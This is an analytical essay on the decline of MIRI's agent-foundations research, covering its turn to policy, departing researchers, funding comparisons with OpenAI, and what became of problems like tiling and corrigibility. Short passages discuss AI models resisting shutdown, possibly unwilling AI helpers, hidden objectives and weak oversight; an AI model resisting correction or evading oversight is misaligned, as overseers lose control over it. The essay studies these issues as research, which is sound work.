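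*AGI Ruin* also tries to explain the state of the field. Yudkowsky thought most researchers chose problems that let them publish and appear to succeed, so an extra billion dollars would mostly produce noise. Soares was milder in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He believed humanity could solve technical problems of this difficulty when it tried, but he saw nobody working on the hard parts.

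These judgements are difficult to test. Yudkowsky cared about whether a method would work on a superintelligence, so success with existing systems could not change his mind much. He also offered little evidence about why other researchers chose their problems. He was open to experiments. His own remaining ideas were in machine learning, and he said he would need trusted colleagues and an organisation that would keep the results private. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other groups, and it often encouraged applicants to work at Redwood, a new laboratory that ran alignment experiments.

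### From research to policy

MIRI's leaders lost hope in research some time before they turned to policy. In September 2021, a guest in a discussion with Yudkowsky suggested making the public afraid of AI to slow every project down. Yudkowsky asked what the point of a three-month or two-year delay would be "if we all die at the end". He thought public fear was too hard to steer, and that officials might respond by trying to build AGI first. In March 2023, he argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs.

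MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

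In the update, MIRI named policy, communications and research as its objectives, and said that research would probably come last. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If that was not yet possible, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

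Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter that year, reported that Malo Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive and that Soares had become president. MIRI was also starting a team to research the technical side of AI regulation and hoped it would have five to eight members by the end of the year.

One staff member dissented in the strategy update. They accepted the policy work as a short-term measure, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer term. They proposed using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulation, alongside more experimental work.

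In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that it would part with the agent-foundations team at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group for which MIRI would hold restricted funds, as it did for the forecasting group AI Impacts. They decided that a separation made the most sense, but did not explain why they rejected the alternatives. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work". Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) says that MIRI eliminated the team.

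MIRI parted with the team for reasons other than an imminent shortage of money. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it was hiring for communications and policy research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they called for an international halt to superintelligence development.

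### The argument from lack of time

MIRI never set out its reasoning about the team as a formal argument, but its statements suggest the following one.

1. AGI will probably arrive within about ten years.
2. Agent foundations will probably not produce what people need by then.
3. Late or incomplete results will do little to prevent a catastrophe.
4. Policy work offers a better chance for the same effort.
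5. MIRI should therefore move its effort from agent foundations to policy.

The forecast of AGI reflects what MIRI's staff believed. In autumn 2023 the institute polled most of its researchers on the number of years until AGI. The median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6. The majority said fewer than ten, and one person said 52. People who join an institute like MIRI are more likely than others to expect AGI soon, so the poll is better evidence of their reasons, which are what matter in judging whether they acted reasonably, than of when AGI will arrive.

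The claim that the theory would come too late follows from a forecast like this even if the theory is good. Suppose that a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, and that the median wait for it is *m* years. The chance of getting it within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If the median wait for success is 30 years, the chance of success is 50 percent within 30 years but only about 17 percent within 8. A researcher who expected to have 30 years and now expects 8 should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of success by about two thirds, even though no theorem has failed and no result has surprised anyone.

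| Years available | What the theory needs | Median wait | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One breakthrough | 30 years | 50% |
| 8 | One breakthrough | 30 years | 17% |
| 30 | One breakthrough | 112 years | 17% |
| 8 | Three breakthroughs in succession | 30 years | 4% |

The last row assumes that each breakthrough is equally hard and must follow the one before. This may be closer to the truth if, as Wentworth guessed, the field was three paradigms away from the right one. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive raises the chance of a breakthrough coming first, because AGI might arrive late. If AGI also has the same chance of arriving in every year, with a median of 8 years, the chance that a single breakthrough comes first is about 21 percent instead of 17.

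The third premise, about late or incomplete results, is weaker. MIRI itself valued deconfusion because it would help developers understand their problem better, and partial understanding can do that. Even the failure of utility indifference had served as a warning that the shutdown problem was unsolved. In the "dignity" post, Yudkowsky was glad that some people would at least know why training an AI to look friendly does not make it friendly. MIRI could reply that such warnings save nobody unless someone also finds a solution. But warnings are useful for persuading governments to stop, which is how MIRI now hoped to prevent a catastrophe. The dissenting staff member had proposed using theory for much the same purpose.

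Whether policy offers a better chance depends on a political judgement that Yudkowsky had reversed since 2021, and the public response of 2023 gave him good grounds for doing so. Still, a better chance in policy is a stronger reason for Soares and Yudkowsky to change their own work than to part with the team. They could write for newspapers and talk to politicians, but a mathematician would not necessarily make a useful lobbyist. Parting with the team would help policy work only by freeing money or the leaders' attention. MIRI did not say how much of either it expected to gain.

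### Whether a pause would make the theory worth keeping

A commenter on the MIRI newsletter saw a contradiction in campaigning for a pause in AI development without supporting the research that the pause would make time for. The commenter argued that a pause is valuable because people can use the extra time, and that even if smarter people eventually finish the work, they would benefit from having as much earlier research as possible.

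Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened, and to projects that would be valuable without one. Its leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though Bensinger himself thought it good on balance that such research existed.

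Soares and Yudkowsky had a further reason. According to the strategy update, both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares rejected a pause meant to give researchers more time. He preferred to "stop entirely" and find another way to a good future, and making AI a science again was his backup plan. He expected most research on how to direct AI to also make AI more powerful, probably sooner than it made AI safe. He also thought officials would be unable to tell real solutions from false ones.

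In the worked example, a government-imposed pause that added 50 years to the original 8 would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 17 to 74 percent. If such a pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, the overall chance rises to only about 23 percent. But MIRI's policy work can succeed only if governments impose a pause, and in that case there would be plenty of time for theory. A shortage of time therefore cannot fully explain why its leaders put so little hope in agent foundations. They must also have thought that enhanced humans would do the work much better, that others would support it, or that the theory was less promising than other research. Bensinger's reply is compatible with all of these.

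### Whether AI could speed the theory up

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that researchers should have theoretical work ready for when AI could help them finish it. The commenter never published the letter because, after talking with the team, they concluded that the team would be better off in its own organisation.

Soares had answered the general argument in *AI as a science*. He thought AI systems would be able to help with capabilities research long before alignment research, and that by the time they could do alignment research they might not be willing to. If AI makes theorists in the example ten times faster during the last two of the eight years, they do the equivalent of 26 years of work, and their chance of success is about 45 percent. If AI also speeds up its own development, so that this period lasts only two months, the chance falls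 to about 16 percent, slightly lower than with no help.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the order in which these abilities appear, which Soares predicted but did not demonstrate. Mathematics may be an exception to his worry about trust, because a simple program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. This objection has grown stronger as AI systems have improved at proving new theorems. Yudkowsky's question to Omohundro remains relevant, since a machine-checked proof is of little use for alignment until someone knows which theorem to prove. Choosing definitions had always been the hardest part of agent foundations to judge.

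### Pessimism about every approach

The table shows why it is hard to infer a loss of confidence from MIRI's decision. A 17 percent chance can mean that a researcher still expects a breakthrough in about 30 years but has only 8, or that the researcher still has 30 years but now expects to need more than a century. Both have the same reason to leave, but only the second has lost confidence in the theory.

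MIRI's official statements mostly describe the first case. The verdict on corrigibility fits the second, and perhaps so does the low hope for agent foundations even if governments stop AI development. Both probably influenced MIRI's leaders, but the shortage of time is better documented.

Their pessimism also had a long history. In 2014, the year of the agenda, the *Financial Times* interviewed Soares and reported that he saw only a 5 percent chance of people building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico where researchers and other important figures seemed willing to cooperate, then less hopeful again, partly because the political situation got worse. Such estimates concern humanity's survival and can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of a theorem, so they are poor evidence of the change that Kuhn's account requires.

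The leaders' view of prosaic alignment fits Kuhn's account even less well. Yudkowsky and Soares had not accepted prosaic alignment as a better rival. They thought it was failing at the same problems and that most of its supporters had not noticed. They moved instead to policy work, which is not a rival theory to agent foundations, so Kuhn would have said they had left the science.

The people who sponsored the agent-foundations research decided to end the programme at MIRI, but those doing most of it still intended to go on. When MIRI announced its separation from the team, it said that Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues would continue as independent researchers.

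## Why researchers left: their own accounts and the money

Abram Demski wanted to keep working on agent foundations when MIRI parted with its team in that field in June 2024. In a post that August, he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken up more since. He had not yet secured any funding, so he had set up a Patreon page where readers could pay him directly.

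Demski still had confidence in his methods after he lost his job. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he expected to. He still regarded tiling as his main research programme and hoped it would also show when people could justifiably trust an AI system. He thought confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still the bottleneck in AI safety.

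Demski had lost confidence in secrecy. His time at MIRI had left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. People there had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was unclear to him what. He also thought that secret research moves significantly more slowly because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. When MIRI adopted its privacy policy in 2018, it had expected secrecy to speed up its research.

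### Lost belief, lost position and other reasons

Scott Garrabrant lost his position at the same time as Demski and, according to MIRI, also planned to continue independently. Vanessa Kosoy has stayed in the field too and leads a small theoretical group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

Wei Dai, who came to doubt updateless decision theory, is the clearest case of a researcher losing belief in the work. Paul Christiano based his argument for prosaic alignment on a forecast about how people would build AGI, and he did not say that the theorems had disappointed him. Yudkowsky and Soares said they turned to policy mainly for lack of time.

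Some well-known researchers who left MIRI had not been working on agent foundations, so they could leave without giving up a belief in the 2014 agenda. Evan Hubinger, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, was already studying prosaic alignment while MIRI employed him. In MIRI's 2020 update, he said his biggest project of the year was probably a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as an explanation of the leading prosaic proposals. Buck Shlegeris, who went on to help found Redwood Research, had been an engineer at MIRI.

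In other cases the reasons are mixed or hard to infer. Jessica Taylor left in 2017, and her 2021 account focuses on secrecy and disagreements about how soon AGI would arrive. Andrew Critch moved to the University of California, Berkeley, but was still publishing open problems about cooperation by proof in 2022. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", turned to genetic methods that might raise human intelligence. That choice would make sense if he thought alignment was too hard for people as they are now, or if he thought the theory had stopped yielding results.

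One early research associate left MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for reasons unrelated to the merits of its research. The associate recalled joining to do the mathematics of decision theory and finding less of it than expected. The associate also had a job at Google and felt overwhelmed by the constant emails about saving the world.

Richard Ngo moved in the other direction. In 2026 he wrote that he had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety. He worked as a research engineer, then studied for a doctorate in philosophy, and later moved to forecasting and AI governance. He took up agent foundations only about 2024, without a strong mathematical background, and explained that it was the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress. He knew the rival approach from inside DeepMind and OpenAI, so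 his move is some evidence that informed people had not all given up on the theory, though it is only one case.

| Researcher | What happened | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Argued for prosaic work from 2016 | Preferred another strategy |
| Taylor | Left MIRI in 2017 | Working conditions and disagreement about timelines |
| Critch | Moved to Berkeley and kept publishing on cooperation by proof | Changed employer |
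| Shlegeris and Hubinger | Left MIRI for Redwood and Anthropic | Had mainly done other work at MIRI |
| Dai | Had mostly stopped work on decision theory by 2023 | Lost belief |
| Benson-Tilsen | Turned to human intelligence enhancement | Unclear |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Turned to policy | Judged time too short |
| Garrabrant and Demski | Lost their jobs in June 2024 | Lost position |
| Kosoy | Leads a theoretical group | Stayed |
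| Ngo | Began agent-foundations work about 2024 | Arrived |

### How far to trust these accounts

A researcher's account of leaving is better evidence of what they were willing to say in public than of why they left. Demski was asking for money, so he had a reason to sound confident. But in March 2025 he and two colleagues published new theorems about tiling, which he probably would not have worked on if he had privately given up on it. Taylor wrote her account four years after she left, by which time she saw MIRI's culture very differently.

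People's beliefs may also follow their rewards. A researcher from a theoretical group, Alignment in Complex Systems (ACS), argued this in a discussion of the second post in Ngo's series, *What just happened?*. In the researcher's view, people want status, money and influence, and their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. They rarely decide to do harm for pay, and greater intelligence only produces cleverer justifications. Ngo's own history fits this argument, since he wrote that the attraction of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he had joined OpenAI.

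If that is right, loss of belief is hard to separate from loss of position. Someone might report that the theory had come to seem less promising when the real change was a job offer from a laboratory. The bias can also run the other way, because a person who has given up a large salary to do theory has a reason to keep thinking it valuable. The argument should therefore lower confidence in all the accounts, including Ngo's, not only in those of people who left.

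The accounts also leave out many relevant people. In 2020 MIRI reported that some staff were leaving but did not name them, and its policy of keeping research private would have made it hard for them to explain which results had disappointed them. Students who read the 2014 agenda and then chose machine learning had no job to resign from, so they had no occasion to explain their choice. Researchers who write long posts about their careers may also be more attached to the community than those who leave quietly. The table's one clear case of lost belief is therefore a minimum, and nobody can estimate the true number from it.

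### What Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a page published by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner, gives the amount as $500,000 and records "strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy later said the grant was small because of the same doubts about value and technical quality raised in its 2016 review.

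In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution the organization had received.

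Two more awards for general support followed. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.65 million over two years to supplement the 2017 grant, and it also lists an award of about $7.7 million.

| Recipient | Award | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Three years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
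| MIRI | Later supplement | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| MIRI | Later award | $7,703,750 | Not stated |

The four awards to MIRI total about $14.6 million, roughly half of what OpenAI received. The difference was much larger at first. Under the two 2017 grants, OpenAI received $10 million a year, eight times MIRI's $1.25 million.

### Ngo's argument about prestige

Ngo argued in the first post of his 2026 series that these amounts reflected deference to prestige. By his account, Karnofsky first heard MIRI's case about AGI in 2007 and rejected it largely because nobody with impressive credentials endorsed it. Karnofsky changed his mind after prominent people, including some machine-learning researchers, praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). But he then gave most of the money to prestigious institutions and little to the people who had made the argument before it was respectable.

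Ngo compared MIRI's grants with those to other groups. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute received twice as much as MIRI's first grant. At about the time of that first grant, a new centre at Berkeley under the AI professor Stuart Russell received ten times as much as MIRI. In 2017 OpenAI received $30 million, university groups almost $10 million and MIRI $3.75 million, about 9 percent of the total.

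Open Philanthropy says it is willing to fund projects that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. Ngo thought that a funder with this approach would have given MIRI more money than it could use, because MIRI had recognised the importance of AGI so early. He also criticised Daniel Dewey for counting AI researchers' lack of interest in agent foundations against it. Most of those researchers did not yet take the risk from AGI seriously, so in Ngo's view Open Philanthropy was relying on the research taste of people who had missed the main point.

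He added that the funder and the recipients were personally close. In its statement about the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ngo thought this circle had shaped what people came to mean by "AI alignment", partly through money and partly through intellectual influence.

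Ngo acknowledged that, as an agent-foundations researcher, he might seem to be promoting his own field. He pointed out that he had not always worked in it and said he had joined because of considerations like these. That makes self-interest a less likely explanation for his views, but he would still benefit if donors agreed with him.

The critic Ben Hoffman had made a related complaint in April 2017, when the OpenAI grant was new. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), he wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He assumed that OpenAI hardly needed the money, since its backers had pledged $1 billion, and argued that the benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety organisation.

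Ngo later cited a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had received only $133 million of the donations pledged. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of its charitable funding, not the 3 percent the pledges implied. Hoffman would then have underestimated how much the money mattered to OpenAI, but the larger share would strengthen the complaint against the funder.

### Replies to Ngo

Defenders of the OpenAI grant reply that comparing it with MIRI's grants is misleading, because Open Philanthropy was buying influence over a company, not research. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a person familiar with the arrangement recalled that OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman had not pressed for money but had presented the grant as an invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if the answer was no. The same person rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without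 the grant, and said that Karnofsky used his board seat to get the company's leaders to spend time on safety.

This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's research was eight times as valuable as MIRI's, but it does not answer Ngo's point about the effect on the field. He thought OpenAI's authority on alignment depended heavily on the respected people who chose to associate with it, and those people could have lent it authority whatever the money was for.

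MIRI's size also limited the grants it could receive. When it announced the 2017 award, MIRI explained that Open Philanthropy now aimed to supply about half of MIRI's annual budget. The funder usually prefers not to exceed half, so that organisations stay independent and other donors keep giving. Under that rule, a small institute could not receive a large grant, whatever the funder thought of its work. Prestige was therefore not the only reason for the difference, although a funder convinced by Ngo's argument could have made an exception.

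The 2017 increase supports Ngo in one respect, because one prominent researcher's praise for logical induction helped bring it about. But Open Philanthropy had spent a year trying to assess the work directly, and Dewey gave several substantive reasons for scepticism besides the opinion of AI researchers. When a subject is too specialised for the funder to judge, relying on an expert who has read the paper is reasonable, and much easier to defend than relying on a field's general reputation.

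Dai raised a different objection, that more money in 2016 would have gone towards MIRI's early plan to build a Friendly AI itself. When asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, he said that it had never clearly retracted the plan and that Taylor had later told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI.

Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and people who had done that would have understood the situation much better before going further.

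Neither of them mentioned that MIRI would probably have used a larger grant in 2016 or 2017 to hire more engineers for its 2017 research directions, as it did in the following years. So Ngo may be right that the funder undervalued MIRI but wrong that more money would have produced more theory.

Yudkowsky has blamed Open Philanthropy's opinions about AI more than its concern for prestige. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, he recalled its staff telling him which two reports represented its view and would determine MIRI's chances of funding. In one, Ajeya Cotra still estimated in 2020 that the median date for AGI was about 30 years away. In the other, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent.

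These beliefs would have had opposite effects on agent foundations. A low estimate of the risk makes all alignment research less urgent, while a long timeline makes slow basic research more attractive, as the funder's advisers had recognised in 2016. The dates also fit Yudkowsky's account poorly, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money in 2020 than the 2017 grant had provided per year. His recollection is more relevant to MIRI's prospects after 2020 than to the earlier turn towards prosaic work.

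### Whether MIRI lacked money

Complaints about funding combine several claims that could be true at different times. One is that MIRI itself was short of money, which is plausible for the years before 2017. The October grant provided $1.25 million a year and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a total of roughly $2.5 million.

MIRI then grew quickly. According to MIRI (2024), its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. Spending peaked in 2020, the year MIRI admitted that its main research programme had largely failed, at about three times the budget implied by the 2017 grant.

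By December 2020, MIRI had received the following support that year:

| Source | Amount in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 |
| Other contributors | About $1.1 million |
| Total | About $6.4 million |

Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of this, well above the half it had once aimed for. The total was still at least $1 million less than MIRI spent. MIRI nevertheless decided against a formal fundraiser that winter, which suggests it was not in financial trouble. It said it had already received strong support and would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

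MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the next few years either. It later said it had not needed one because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. Its spending fell to its lowest level of the period in 2022. MIRI reduced its ambitions before its budget shrank, which is evidence against money as the initial cause.

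However, only part of MIRI's budget went to agent foundations. If each of the four or so theorists in Garrabrant's estimate cost $200,000 a year with overheads, together they would have cost $800,000, or about a tenth of MIRI's spending in 2020. The true figure may be higher, because some theoretical work was private. Even so, MIRI could probably have paid for several more theorists, so the team's small size in those years had more to do with MIRI's priorities and the difficulty of recruiting than with its income.

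*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) described the institute's funding position as much more uncertain than in recent years. But MIRI had parted with the agent-foundations team by then, and it planned to increase its total spending from $5.6 million in 2024 to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. The extra money was for communications and technical AI governance.

### Whether theory's share of the money shrank

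The claim that theory's share of funding shrank has better support. MIRI had been one of the few organisations working on alignment before 2015. By 2017 it was receiving about 9 percent of the grants in Ngo's comparison, while OpenAI and university groups received the rest. Companies and universities were also beginning to spend their own money on prosaic research, and the comparison leaves out that spending.

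Funding for theory can grow even as its share of a field's spending shrinks. Suppose a field spends $5 million a year, half of it on theory, and then grows to $50 million while spending on theory triples. Theory would receive $7.5 million instead of $2.5 million, but its share would fall from 50 to 15 percent. The existing theorists could do more work than before, but they would supply a much smaller part of the teaching, conferences and advice to students, so newcomers would be less likely to meet them.

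This mechanism fits the earlier date for the prosaic turn, because the large grants to other groups came in 2016 and 2017. But it depended more on the intellectual disagreement than Ngo's account suggests. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI little in 2016 because its advisers doubted that MIRI's agenda was relevant. The grants to other groups then increased the number of people who shared the advisers' approach, which made agent foundations look still more marginal.

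Later figures come from a different funder and so cannot show a trend, but they do show that theory's share was still small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million in grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It does not classify the projects by type of research. The clearest candidates for agent foundations are these:

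| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), two awards | $244,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's group | $140,000 |
| Total | $1,437,000 |

This comes to about 4 percent of the round. A broader count might include ACS (recommended $706,000) and PIBBSS (recommended $1,014,000), which supports research on intelligent behaviour in many kinds of systems. That would raise the share to about 9 percent, but much of the money for PIBBSS depended on matching donations from others, and not all of its research concerns theories of agents. The round included many policy and biosecurity projects, so theory's share of the technical research was higher than these percentages.

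MIRI was also the receiving charity for half of the Eisenstat award, so a year after it parted with the team, it was still helping at least one theorist.

### Whether newcomers could earn a living from theory

Before 2020, newcomers could enter the field through MIRI's workshops, internships and summer fellows programme, which Open Philanthropy's supplementary grant helped to fund. But after 2017 MIRI hired mainly engineers, so a mathematician who wanted to work on the 2014 agenda had a much smaller chance of a permanent job there than one would expect from its growing budget. Hardly any other organisation employed people to work on that agenda.

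The search for money after June 2024 shows how little there was outside MIRI. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone helping the former team described plans for an organisation to handle the team's money and administration. The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and the commenter expected a loose arrangement of individual researchers at first. Another commenter thought the separation might help, because donors who disagreed with MIRI's political campaign could now support the theory alone.

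AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. A person involved reported that AFFINE had received only relatively small amounts, that the researchers still had no institutional home, and that they would probably have to apply for money individually. If a researcher costs $120,000 a year, the $244,000 AFFINE was awarded in 2025 would pay for two people for a year, with almost nothing left for training anyone else.

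The researcher from ACS wrote in the discussion under *What just happened?* that the group had also struggled to keep people and raise funds. At a retreat in early 2023, its members had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps. They decided not to publish these ideas and went on studying agents made up of other agents. The researcher thought that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Another participant in the discussion expected to earn ten times as much by taking a job in capabilities research.

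That difference in pay matters even when theorists can find some funding. A researcher might take a well-paid laboratory job over a one-year grant while thinking the theory just as promising. The choice would still look like a judgement about the research, particularly if the researcher later came to believe that the laboratory's work was more useful.

Newcomers still had some ways into the field. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a $25,000 grant, classes about half of the technical research at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, as basic research. That category included agent foundations, interpretability and evaluations of AI systems. AFFINE later held a seminar. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* describes plans for a second seminar and a longer fellowship, and a hope of eventually building a hub to support several research organisations.

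People could get paid to learn the theory for a few months, and some established researchers could get grants, but a long career was much harder to arrange. This shortage of long-term funding was most severe after MIRI gave up its agent-foundations team, eight years after Christiano argued for prosaic alignment. It cannot explain why he and other researchers chose prosaic alignment in 2016, but it is a good explanation of why few people took up agent foundations again once MIRI stopped paying for it.

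## Whether prosaic alignment solved the problems, and what theoretical work continued

The shortage of jobs in agent foundations would matter little if prosaic researchers had meanwhile solved the problems on MIRI's agenda. The programme would have ended the way Kuhn thought paradigms usually end, with researchers leaving for a rival that succeeded where the old approach failed.

A successful rival theory can leave some old questions unanswered. Kuhn pointed out that the phlogiston theory had explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. Chemists accepted losing this explanation when they adopted Antoine Lavoisier's theory of burning because his theory did much better on the problems they cared about most. Prosaic researchers might likewise have solved a given problem on the agent-foundations agenda, restated it to suit neural networks, managed without a solution, or ignored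 it.

### What became of each problem

The tiling problem concerned an AI that has to trust a successor it cannot predict. Prosaic researchers have mostly restated it as the problem of how people will supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several approaches, including weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supplies the training signal for a stronger one and researchers measure how well the stronger model performs.

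Such experiments produce measurements, but only for the models researchers have tested. They also depend on a supervisor that detects the other model's mistakes. Arb Research lists *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, as a criticism of AI supervision. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, neither is a reliable check on the other. The theoretical and practical versions of the problem still overlap. One 2025 post treats keeping a self-improving AI aligned as a feedback control problem, and the survey lists the post under both tiling agents and AI supervision.

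Prosaic alignment researchers have largely managed without a theory of logical uncertainty. They can train a model on questions with known answers, then check whether the claims it assigns 90 percent confidence are true about 90 percent of the time. Passing this test does not guarantee that the model's confidence is accurate on questions nobody can check.

A version of the original problem has returned in the study of neural networks. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to predict a network's outputs by analysing its structure, with a guarantee that the predictions are at least as accurate as such sampling. People have the whole program and are uncertain only about what it computes, as with a distant digit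 of π. The goal is proving difficult. In 2025 David Matolcsi, listed as an ARC researcher in the previous year's survey, published a post on obstacles in ARC's agenda.

Decision theory is the topic that prosaic researchers have come closest to ignoring. A company can train a useful assistant without solving Newcomb's problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists test questions about Newcomb-like problems, but these can be used only to test how a model reasons, not to determine how it should. Logical counterfactuals have no obvious prosaic counterpart. On the theoretical side, Cole Wyeth and colleagues worked in 2025 on "grains of truth", starting beliefs that give some probability to what the other agents in a game really do. Their version is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody can generally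 tell when it has.

Corrigibility has received more attention. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind investigated whether models that resisted shutdown were trying to preserve themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. Developers can fix ambiguity by writing clearer instructions, but the 2015 shutdown problem was about an agent that understands its instructions perfectly and still has a reason to resist. Good behaviour in current models therefore does not solve it.

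Theorists have not solved it either. Elliott Thornley developed the proposal for agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal would conflict with it, but he criticized this proposal in *Serious Flaws in CAST* in 2025. *Orthodox Problems*, a page from the 2025 survey, lists six research agendas that could help with corrigibility and 24 that could help with specifying values.

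Language models work well enough in a world too large for them to represent exactly, although nobody has a full theory of how an agent should do this. Prosaic researchers have therefore asked what existing models know about themselves. The survey's *Evals* page lists 11 papers on tests of situational awareness and self-awareness. Theorists have kept working on the general question. Wyeth and Hutter formally described how agents like Hutter's AIXI fail when they are part of their own environment. Marcus Ogren published a "non-monotonic" version of infra-Bayesianism for physical agents, meant to address the restriction that such an agent could never prefer that a computation not run.

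The part of *Embedded Agency* that prosaic researchers used most was subsystem alignment, which concerns systems whose parts develop conflicting goals. These researchers now audit trained models for hidden objectives and build detectors for deception.

| Problem | Prosaic response | Theoretical work since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trust | Restated as the supervision of stronger models | Tiling theorems with strong assumptions |
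| Logical uncertainty | Managed without a theory | ARC's attempt to predict what networks compute |
| Decision theory | Mostly ignored | Agents that predict one another |
| Corrigibility | Restated as tests of existing models | New proposals, at least one with serious flaws |
| Embedded world-models | Managed without a theory, with tests of self-knowledge | Formal accounts of AIXI's failures |
| Subsystem alignment | Restated and widely studied | Little separate work |

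Prosaic researchers did not solve any of these problems in the general form MIRI posed. That would hardly matter if people can build safe AI without general solutions, as supporters of prosaic alignment believe.

### The case that events vindicated the prosaic side

Since Christiano made his cautious prediction in 2016, companies have come much closer to AGI by training larger neural networks on more data. Even Ngo agrees in *What just happened?* that people learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence in the process. He also credits Christiano with correctly expecting much more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Gradual progress helps the prosaic side because researchers can study many generations of increasingly capable systems before the most dangerous one arrives.

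Another advantage of prosaic methods is that people can test them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on human ratings of its answers. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those from a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Tests can also show that a method is disappointing. In 2025 DeepMind researchers reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's internal activity into features people may be able to understand, and made research on them a lower priority. Agent-foundations researchers can refute a proposal with a counterexample, as they did with utility indifference, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a whole line of research will be useful.

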